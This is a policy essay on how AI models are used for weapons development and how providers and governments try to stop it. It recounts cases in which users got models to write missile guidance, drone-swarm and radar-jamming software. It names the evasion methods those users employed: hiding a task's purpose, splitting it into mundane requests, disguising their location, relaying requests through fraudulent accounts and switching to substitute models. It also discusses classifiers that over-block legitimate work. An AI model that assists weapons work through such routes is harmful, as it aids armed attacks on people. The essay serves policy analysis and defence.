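If safeguards inside a downloadable, or open-weight, model are so weak, a developer could choose not to release it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes what the public would lose. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for faults and check its developer's claims. Hospitals and other organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run a model on their own systems when responding to an attack.

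Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, makes open-weight models, so its commercial interest is as strong as Anthropic's on the other side. But AISI, which sells no models, lists several of the same benefits. The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

Releasing model weights clearly benefits safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. Much of this work requires access to weights, though not always those of the newest or most capable model. A security team has a better reason than these researchers to want a current model if its attackers have the latest ones.

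Both sides in a war can obtain an open-weight model, as they can DJI's drones. A small Ukrainian manufacturer can use it as freely as a Russian one, and no company can cut either of them off. Whether that is better than letting a few American companies decide whom to serve depends largely on how much one trusts the decisions of those companies and their government.

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer keep many of the benefits of open release and still have a chance to change its mind. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. If the partners had found something alarming, the company could have stopped before publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

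Such tests reveal only the dangers that somebody looks for. The framework's red lines, which are supposed to halt a release, cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. None covers conventional weapons, so a model could pass every test and still write good guidance software for an attack drone. Developers could add simulations like Anthropic's to their checks. If a model scored too well, the developer would have to delay the release or keep the model on its own servers, because nobody has yet shown how to remove this skill from the weights while keeping the model useful as an engineer's assistant.

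## Monitoring and blocking weapons work on hosted models

Unlike the developer of a downloadable model, a company that hosts a model can watch for weapons work and cut off the people doing it. Anthropic did this in the six cases from China, Russia and Yemen that it described in September 2026, but Claude had already done a good deal of work for each operation.

Anthropic bases the bans on its usage policy, which forbids customers to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. This is much like Meta's ban on military uses of Llama, but Anthropic can look for people who break its rule.

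### How a provider finds weapons work

A provider can start by refusing to serve certain countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or China. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from Russia, but describes Russian propagandists who used it anyway. A provider can see where a connection appears to come from but not where the user really is, and the users in both of Anthropic's Russian weapons cases disguised their location.

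Some people get past regional limits unintentionally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. In ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. CNN reports that one person doing surveillance work, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, thought the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot declined to comment.

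Identity checks have a similar weakness. A provider can check a name or a payment card, but these may be false, and even a real name does not show who the person works for. One of the Chinese users in the weapons cases posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

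While someone uses a model, programs called classifiers screen the requests and answers and block those that seem to concern a forbidden subject. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares one of them to a spam filter. A classifier can recognise a request that describes a weapon, but it can't tell what ordinary-looking code is for unless the user says. The model's own training to refuse has the same limitation. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was writing malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the individual tasks looked harmless.

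A human investigator can read an account's whole history, link it to other accounts and notice, for example, that the user's test target is always a place on the Ukrainian front. Since 2025 Anthropic has also run classifiers on conversations after they take place, to find people who have got past its filters on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But investigators can read only what the company has kept, and some business customers use a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not store their conversations.

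If investigators find a breach, the company can ban every account it can connect to the user, but the same person may sign up again under another name. The company can also warn other AI developers and governments. Unlike a company, a government can raid an office or seize a shipment. Anthropic passed on information about the group in Yemen but does not say what the recipients did with it.

### Three missile programmes in Yemen

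The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a very fast weapon that can manoeuvre in flight. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the group, but according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context makes clear that it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

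The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, in place of human engineers. The group ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the first one's code. Together the copies produced software to steer and stabilise a flying weapon, and tested it in simulated flights.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The company does not say how many requests were blocked or let through, so readers cannot tell whether the blocks delayed the group by an afternoon or several months.

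The group eventually fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was using Claude again to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service.

The engineers' questions about the failure also show that the group still had at least one working account after it had launched a rocket.

It is hard to judge how much Claude helped the group. Anthropic says that it had only a limited view of the programme, and that the people in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The Houthis were firing ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia years before Claude existed. So Claude probably saved the group work more than it taught them anything they could not have learned elsewhere.

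In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) predicted that there would be more such cases because AI makes expertise available to more people. A commenter replied that second-year university students do comparable guidance work as group projects. That may be true of guiding a small rocket, but hardly of guiding a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres.

Saving labour can still matter a great deal to a group that cannot easily hire engineers. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier, models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software. All six weapons cases, including the one in Yemen, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

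### Weapons software in Russia and China

A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it so that a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order the explosive to detonate without a human decision. They trained the software's image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as their demonstration target. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

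The team claimed to be funded by Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Investigators linked nine accounts to the team and found that eight had done only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer checking each account separately could reasonably have cleared those eight.

A defence researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming an opponent's radar and planning attacks on its air defences. The software ranked targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them over campaigns lasting several days. Partway through the software's 12 versions, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

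Anthropic found links between this user and the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. Researchers from the same academy had helped build ChatBIT. Meta learned of ChatBIT only from a published paper, whereas Anthropic discovered the jamming software through its own investigation and could cut off the user's access.

Another user in China mostly wanted help with paperwork, including a specification for a system that aims and times weapons against incoming torpedoes and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the Chinese navy, but could not identify the firm. The user had Claude review each draft of the proposal as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Claude also wrote parts of the control software.

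Defence engineers spend much of their time on specifications, test plans and compliance documents, so a model that helps with this paperwork can contribute significantly to a weapon. A filter that looks for dangerous formulas or designs could easily miss such help.

### When every request looks ordinary

Requests for help buying parts give classifiers even less evidence of weapons work. In the second Russian case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and draft tenders and emails. The goods, which had both civilian and military uses, included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in Russia's government and defence industry, though it could not confirm this for every order.

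Any importer sends emails like these, and Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane". The most incriminating documents were briefings for the manager's director, which acknowledged that European controls blocked direct supply and explained how to get round them through middlemen, as Russian drone makers have done. A manager who never mentioned the controls to Claude would have been much harder to tell from a legitimate buyer.

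The manager had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. A rule against weapons would not obviously cover a hospital, but a regional limit covers all of the manager's work. However, regional limits also shut out people in Russia with no connection to the war.

In the sixth case, a user in China who led a team of three collected public information about foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or other radiation, and the companies that supply their parts. Over dozens of sessions, the team produced briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report on one foreign military's programmes. Researchers at a Western think tank might ask nearly the same questions. Anthropic objected to the user's location and to the purpose of the work, which was to help China copy or counter the weapons. A classifier that reads one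 question at a time cannot reliably detect either.

### What the bans prevented

Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the users in the four weapons-development cases. The bans ended their work with Claude, at least for a time, and may have slowed the projects. But Anthropic overstates the effect when it says the bans "shut down the whole operation", because the group in Yemen kept its offline simulation toolkit and the researcher in China was already running another model on an internal network.

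Only the drone swarm case has a known starting date. The freelancers began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's account covers operations the company had stopped by the end of August, so they had at most three and a half months. In the other cases, 12 versions of a targeting program and many drafts of a 200-page proposal suggest that the users had time to work.

Anthropic has sometimes caught projects early. In June it banned an account used to build a platform for spying on people in Iran and the Gulf before the platform was operational, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The missiles and the drone swarm apparently weren't operational either, though users can write a lot of software in a few months.

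Anthropic does not say whether any of the six came back. It evidently thought they might, because it added monitoring for new accounts after the procurement and directed-energy cases. A biological case that the company describes in more detail shows that banned users can return. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with an application for a grant to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through partner companies that did not store their conversations.

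The operator had also arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. With this kind of substitution, the customer may not notice that a safeguard has worked. Anthropic says it warned the other AI developers affected. Such warnings can help when the substitute is another hosted model, but not when it is an open-weight one. A user who switches to an open-weight model loses some capability, but Anthropic says these models are close enough behind that "the gap should not be mistaken for safety".

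The chance that a control on a hosted model holds (h in the first section's formula) may be high for a single openly worded request but low for a whole project. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of forbidden requests, and each reworded attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 times then has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

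Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer isn't enough to build a missile. But the person who got one answer in 20 attempts also left 19 blocked requests behind, and in the biological case a blocked request led investigators to the whole platform. A filter that a determined user can eventually get past is still useful if someone investigates the requests it blocks.

### New classifiers and their false alarms

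Anthropic's older filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*. After finding the conventional-weapons cases, the company added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Anthropic says the new classifiers "will be imperfect" because the same engineering has civilian uses, but that it is better to start with something and improve it.

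Anthropic has not said how often the new classifiers catch weapons work or block innocent work. It did publish figures in 2025 for a classifier that looks for questions about nuclear weapons. In its preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of such questions and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent of the test conversations correctly.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from synthetic conversations. About 73 percent of those conversations were about nuclear weapons, if the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2 percent of weapons questions it missed and these mistakes made up 3.8 percent of the whole test. The share must be tiny among real users, so false alarms matter much more in real use.

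If 100 out of 10 million conversations about engineering concerned a weapon, a classifier that catches 95 percent of weapons work and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would find 95 of the 100. It would also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. The company could reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss more weapons work.

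Nuclear weapons work is also easier to filter than drone weapons work. Few people need to discuss how to build a nuclear bomb, and the vocabulary is distinctive, whereas drone software has many civilian users. A filter may block an engineer with a legitimate product, who then has to explain it, wait for an appeal or switch to a less capable model.

Users in other fields have already complained about unnecessary blocks. SC Media reports that after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, users said its filters were blocking ordinary software development, computational biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85 percent to curb false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company still barred virology and toxicology work with both beneficial and harmful uses.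 Some of the removed blocks may have been justified, but Anthropic would probably not have removed so many unless a large share were unnecessary.

A company can hide its safeguards to make them harder to test. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5, hoping to aim the safeguards more narrowly and cause fewer false alarms. It later apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone who does not know that a safeguard has interfered with an answer cannot appeal or correct for it, which is a serious problem for an engineer who relies on that answer.

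The usage policy also hinders lawful defence work. A Ukrainian company that used Claude to write the same drone software as the Russian freelancers would also be designing a weapon, so the clause that ConductAtlas quotes would forbid it too. Like the geofence that DJI offered Ukraine, the rule applies equally to both armies. A provider can make exceptions for customers it has vetted, as Meta did for some governments, but it then has to decide whose weapons are acceptable.

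### Who reads the conversations?

An automated system may be able to block a request without anyone seeing it, but investigating a request requires a person to read it. In the invented example above, staff would have to read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 95 about weapons, unless they had another way to narrow the search. Those innocent conversations could contain trade secrets, unpublished research or personal matters.

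In the Russian drone case, for example, investigators evidently examined the eight accounts that had not been used for weapons work closely enough to describe their contents as ordinary freelance work. They had good reason to look, since the accounts belonged to the same group. But the accounts may also have contained code from some of the freelancers' lawful clients, who would not have been asked for permission.

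Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that anyone who uses Claude Code at work gives Anthropic their instructions and the resulting code, and that the company will "trawl through those things". The reader also doubted that the company could keep the material safe. Many customers probably accept some monitoring when they agree to the terms, as they do with email providers that scan for malicious software. But a conversation with an AI model can reveal more than an email, because people use the model to work out ideas they have not yet shown anyone.

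Zero-retention services protect customers against this, but the operator of the biological research platform used one to hide its customers' requests. If a provider refused to offer these services, hospitals and law firms would go to another supplier, or perhaps run open-weight models themselves. The provider could instead offer them only to customers whose identity and business it has checked carefully. That would not have been enough in the biological case if the partner companies that gave the researchers access to Claude were legitimate.

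John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raises the concern in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to make "value judgments at societal scale" about what is safe, without democratic oversight. An Anthropic employee who bans an account for designing weapons is enforcing the company's own rule. The user may not have broken any law, and no court reviews the decision.

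### Checking the company's account

Nearly everything known about the six cases comes from Anthropic, which also decided what details to leave out. There are good reasons to withhold technical details of a missile, but without them outsiders cannot check how useful Claude's answers were. WDBO notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. A dramatic account of catching wrongdoers could help its reputation, though admitting that its model had worked on ballistic missiles might hurt it.

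Another part of the same publication has some outside support. Anthropic says Russian hackers used Claude at nearly every stage of an espionage campaign in which they compromised hotel internet services to reach their targets. Microsoft had described the hackers' method in July 2026, two months earlier. The weapons cases seem to have no comparable confirmation.

Other AI companies publish reports on misuse, but the recent ones mostly concern subjects other than weapons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian propaganda. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Google saw Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious software aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises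 an earlier Google report in which Chinese hackers used the company's Gemini model to research US military organisations.

None of these accounts describes anyone designing a missile or a drone. Weapons makers might prefer Claude because it is good at writing software, but other companies might equally have found such cases and not published them, or might not have looked. Anthropic says the misuse it found is "not just a Claude problem".

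The best independent evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes secret tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning an attack. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. But the investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards on all four platforms, and obtained a usable plan from each in under 12 hours. One plan involved a drone attack on the electricity grid.

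Planning an attack is a different task from writing guidance software, and the tests took place before Anthropic announced its new weapons classifiers. The tests lasted only hours, so they could not measure whether company investigators would have noticed a months-long project. But they support Anthropic's admission that its safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and they suggest that the other three companies have the same problem, whether or not they have published any weapons cases.

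## Export controls applied to AI models

A company that hosts a model decides whom to ban and what to block. A government that finds this inadequate can use export law, which already covers drone engines and missile parts. In June 2026 the United States applied export law to an AI model for the first time. The order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every user, one of them for almost three weeks. But it did not apply to the models used in any of the six weapons cases that Anthropic reported that September.

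### Why a model fits export law badly

Export officials are used to physical goods shipped across borders. But a model's weights can be downloaded from abroad, and people in other countries can use a hosted model without receiving its weights.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, control physical goods and also "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. If a laboratory in California gives controlled source code to an engineer from India, the law treats this "deemed export" as a shipment to India. Giving a foreign national a model's weights would probably count as an export too.

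Published technology is normally exempt from export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research. The exemption covers publicly available information that people may pass on without restriction, which seems to include model weights that anyone may download and share.

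As a result, a developer that gives its weights to everyone, including foreign armies, probably needs no export licence, even though the law can apply to one that keeps its weights secret and monitors how customers use the model.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

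The rule did not cover open-weight models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computing had gone into it. This exemption was a version of the "foreign availability" test, and it meant that every strong open-weight release would exempt more closed models without any official deciding to relax the rule.

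The rule would have done little about weaponization. The Chinese military laboratories that built on Llama and DeepSeek were using open-weight models. Developers of closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The rule did set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad, which might have made theft harder. Its main purpose seems to have been to keep the best American models from rivals.

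GAO notes that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

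Formal repeal has been slower. BIS sent the White House a final rule on the subject in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). So the government still had a control on closed weights when it became alarmed about two new models that June, but it had promised not to use that control and chose a different tool.

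### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic would need a licence to restore access. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for something, without first publishing a rule or adding anything to a control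 list.

The stated reason for the controls was the risk of military use. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

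Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the test.

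The government could have made a stronger argument. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a broader method of bypassing Fable's safeguards might have given the public abilities that no weaker model had. Nobody had found such a method, though Anthropic accepts that someone probably will eventually.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, for example to distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not restrict.

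The government restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex. Like the Starlink whitelist in Ukraine, the annex meant the company did not have to guess who was a legitimate user. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day.

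By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards so that it could test them.

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an export order. It limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because officials asked it to, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI may have been more willing to agree because a competitor had just lost its best products overnight.

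### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Anthropic's customers never received its weights, so the directive depended on treating access to a model as an export.

Under the Commerce Department's earlier guidance, however, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a "release" of it. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, which lawmakers would have little need for if BIS already had that power.

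The department's most promising reply is that access to a model may eventually give foreign developers much of what its weights would, if they can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Harvard Law Review is sceptical that access to a chatbot should count as a deemed export because a user might laboriously copy the model, since the regulations already deal with a similar case. Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, reaches its users as object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with much work, recover the source code from it, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

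The order was also much broader than the military-intelligence provision it cited. That provision concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Lutnick also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had carried out the consultation that law requires, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

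Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access because it employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government could send another such letter, and its legality would be uncertain because no court ruled on the first.

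If access counts as an export, the United States could require licences before anyone in Russia or Yemen uses an American model. This would give legal force to the regional limits that companies set voluntarily, though users could still disguise their location.

The directive was poorly suited to preventing weaponization. It did not restrict the Claude models used in the weapons cases, so the Russian drone-swarm team could have kept working through the shutdown. The government was worried about cyberattacks, such as a spy service breaking into a network. These are a serious danger, but preventing them does not stop anyone from building a drone.

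### GLM-5.2, released the next day

On 13 June Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows any use, including military use. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai marketed the model by promising borderless access to any business with its own hardware. They call the release "the market's reply" to the directive and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may have chosen the date in response to the directive, but it could not have built the model in a day, so GLM-5.2 would probably have come out at about that time anyway.

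The release of GLM-5.2 is good evidence that an American licence controls only part of the supply of AI models, because anyone the directive had shut out could download it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare the models' abilities or count the customers who switched, so they do not show that GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5, let alone Mythos 5. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity to argue that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own. If that estimate is right, someone who needed the most advanced abilities could not have got them by downloading a model the next morning.

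The substitutes were already good enough for easier work. If Anthropic's tests are sound, Kimi K2.7 could do everything described in Amazon's report. Substitution (r in the first section's formula) would then be nearly complete for those tasks and lower for harder ones.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to OpenRouter, a platform where customers can choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the directive, and low prices could explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing than most to change models.

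The directive may still have given cautious customers a reason to move from hosted services to open-weight models. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Most of them have nothing to hide, but if many customers leave hosted services for fear of a sudden cut-off, the providers will see less of what people do with AI, including any work on weapons.

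### After publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that users cannot easily avoid, which rules out downloading a file.

Computing power is a more plausible target for controls. The largest open-weight models need specialised chips, and customs officers can stop a shipment of chips just as they can stop a drone engine. The Chinese military laboratory that asked suppliers for 16 Nvidia chips could already choose from free models. Companies that rent out computing power can also check their customers.

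Neither control would do much about smaller models. Hedlin notes that some now run on a personal device, and any model that an army puts on a small drone will have to be similarly small. Controls on chips are therefore more likely to slow a laboratory that trains or runs large models than a workshop that loads a small one onto a drone.

The remaining opportunity to control a model's weights comes before publication, when they exist in only a few places. A government could require a licence to release them. But according to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. According to another article there, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models.

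A more promising proposal in Tech Policy Press also calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This duty suits weaponization better than an export licence because it does not depend on the downloader's nationality. But developers cannot yet remove drone-guidance skills from a useful model, so for this risk the only way to comply might be not to publish the model.

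### Would licensing weights restrict free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government blocks a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks a lot like prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The argument against protecting weights is similar to the argument against giving them copyright, since no person chose the numbers to express anything. They still conclude that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint. Developers usually publish weights with code and research papers, so a licensing system could delay protected speech even if the weights are not protected.

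Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In practice, such protections usually mean published criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a court. They would suit arms control reasonably well, since a developer that knows which results would block a release can test for them beforehand. The June directive offered none of these protections, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

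Free speech is a weaker objection to controls on chips, which are goods, and to a narrow order against supplying a foreign army.

### China's draft controls

China has taken nearly the opposite approach to online access. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A company would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but foreign customers could still send questions to a model in China.

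Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, much as in the United States. Exporters of other open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

| Measure | Use of a hosted model from abroad | Release of new open weights | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Not covered | Exempt | Not enforced |
| US directive, June 2026 | Licence needed for two models | Not covered | Lifted on 30 June |
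| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Exempt | Simplified licence for listed technologies | Still a draft |

The simplified licence could be important because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese official who can delay a release can restrict the world's supply in a way that no American official can. It is uncertain how China would use this power. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

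Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China's commerce ministry says that one aim of its draft export controls is to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The controls are better suited to other aims, such as keeping valuable technology from China's rivals by restricting where companies install advanced models. They do not apply to the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek or Qwen at home, and they exempt online access, the easiest route for a foreign weapons designer. American policy has had mixed motives too. Tech Policy Press reports that, before the Chinese draft, some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

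### When the answer itself is controlled

Export law bears most directly on weaponization when it covers a model's output. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data", meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. A diagram of a missile guidance system is equally useful whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it, and Just Security argues that the rules apply in both cases.

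The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of defence articles. An expert who had once made export-control classifications for the State Department helped judge the answers. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category when asked plain questions, without any attempt to get round its safeguards. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and it keeps the categories secret. The test shows that models can produce such information, but not how often they do or how much it would help an engineer.

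If a model gives controlled data to someone in China, the company that runs the model is the party most likely to count as the exporter, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties do not require intent, so the company could be liable even if it had banned weapons work and a user had bypassed its filters.

The exemption for published information protects developers only partly. Models learn largely from public text, and an answer that repeats a textbook is probably exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and giving that guidance to one person is not the same as publishing it.

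Companies cannot easily comply with export controls. An expert may need hours to classify a single piece of technical information, and the answer can depend on the recipient's nationality. Anthropic could not check nationality even when its two best models were at stake. Blocking everything that might be controlled would rule out much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing. Managers can at least log how their staff use unreleased models and screen those with access, as universities and defence firms do for other controlled work.

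Strict liability could also discourage openness, because a provider that publishes an account of how its model helped a foreign missile programme might be supplying evidence against itself. The public depends on such voluntary disclosures, so regulators should protect providers that look for these cases and report them.

The article recommends concentrating on the most dangerous fields, accepting that filters will sometimes fail, and taking account of what foreign models can already produce. This approach would have applied to the guidance software in Yemen and the jamming software in China, regardless of which Claude model wrote the code. It would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, which the article does not discuss. When an engineer in another country runs a downloaded model on a local computer, the developer does not know about the request and the answer never crosses a border.

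## When a government insists on military use

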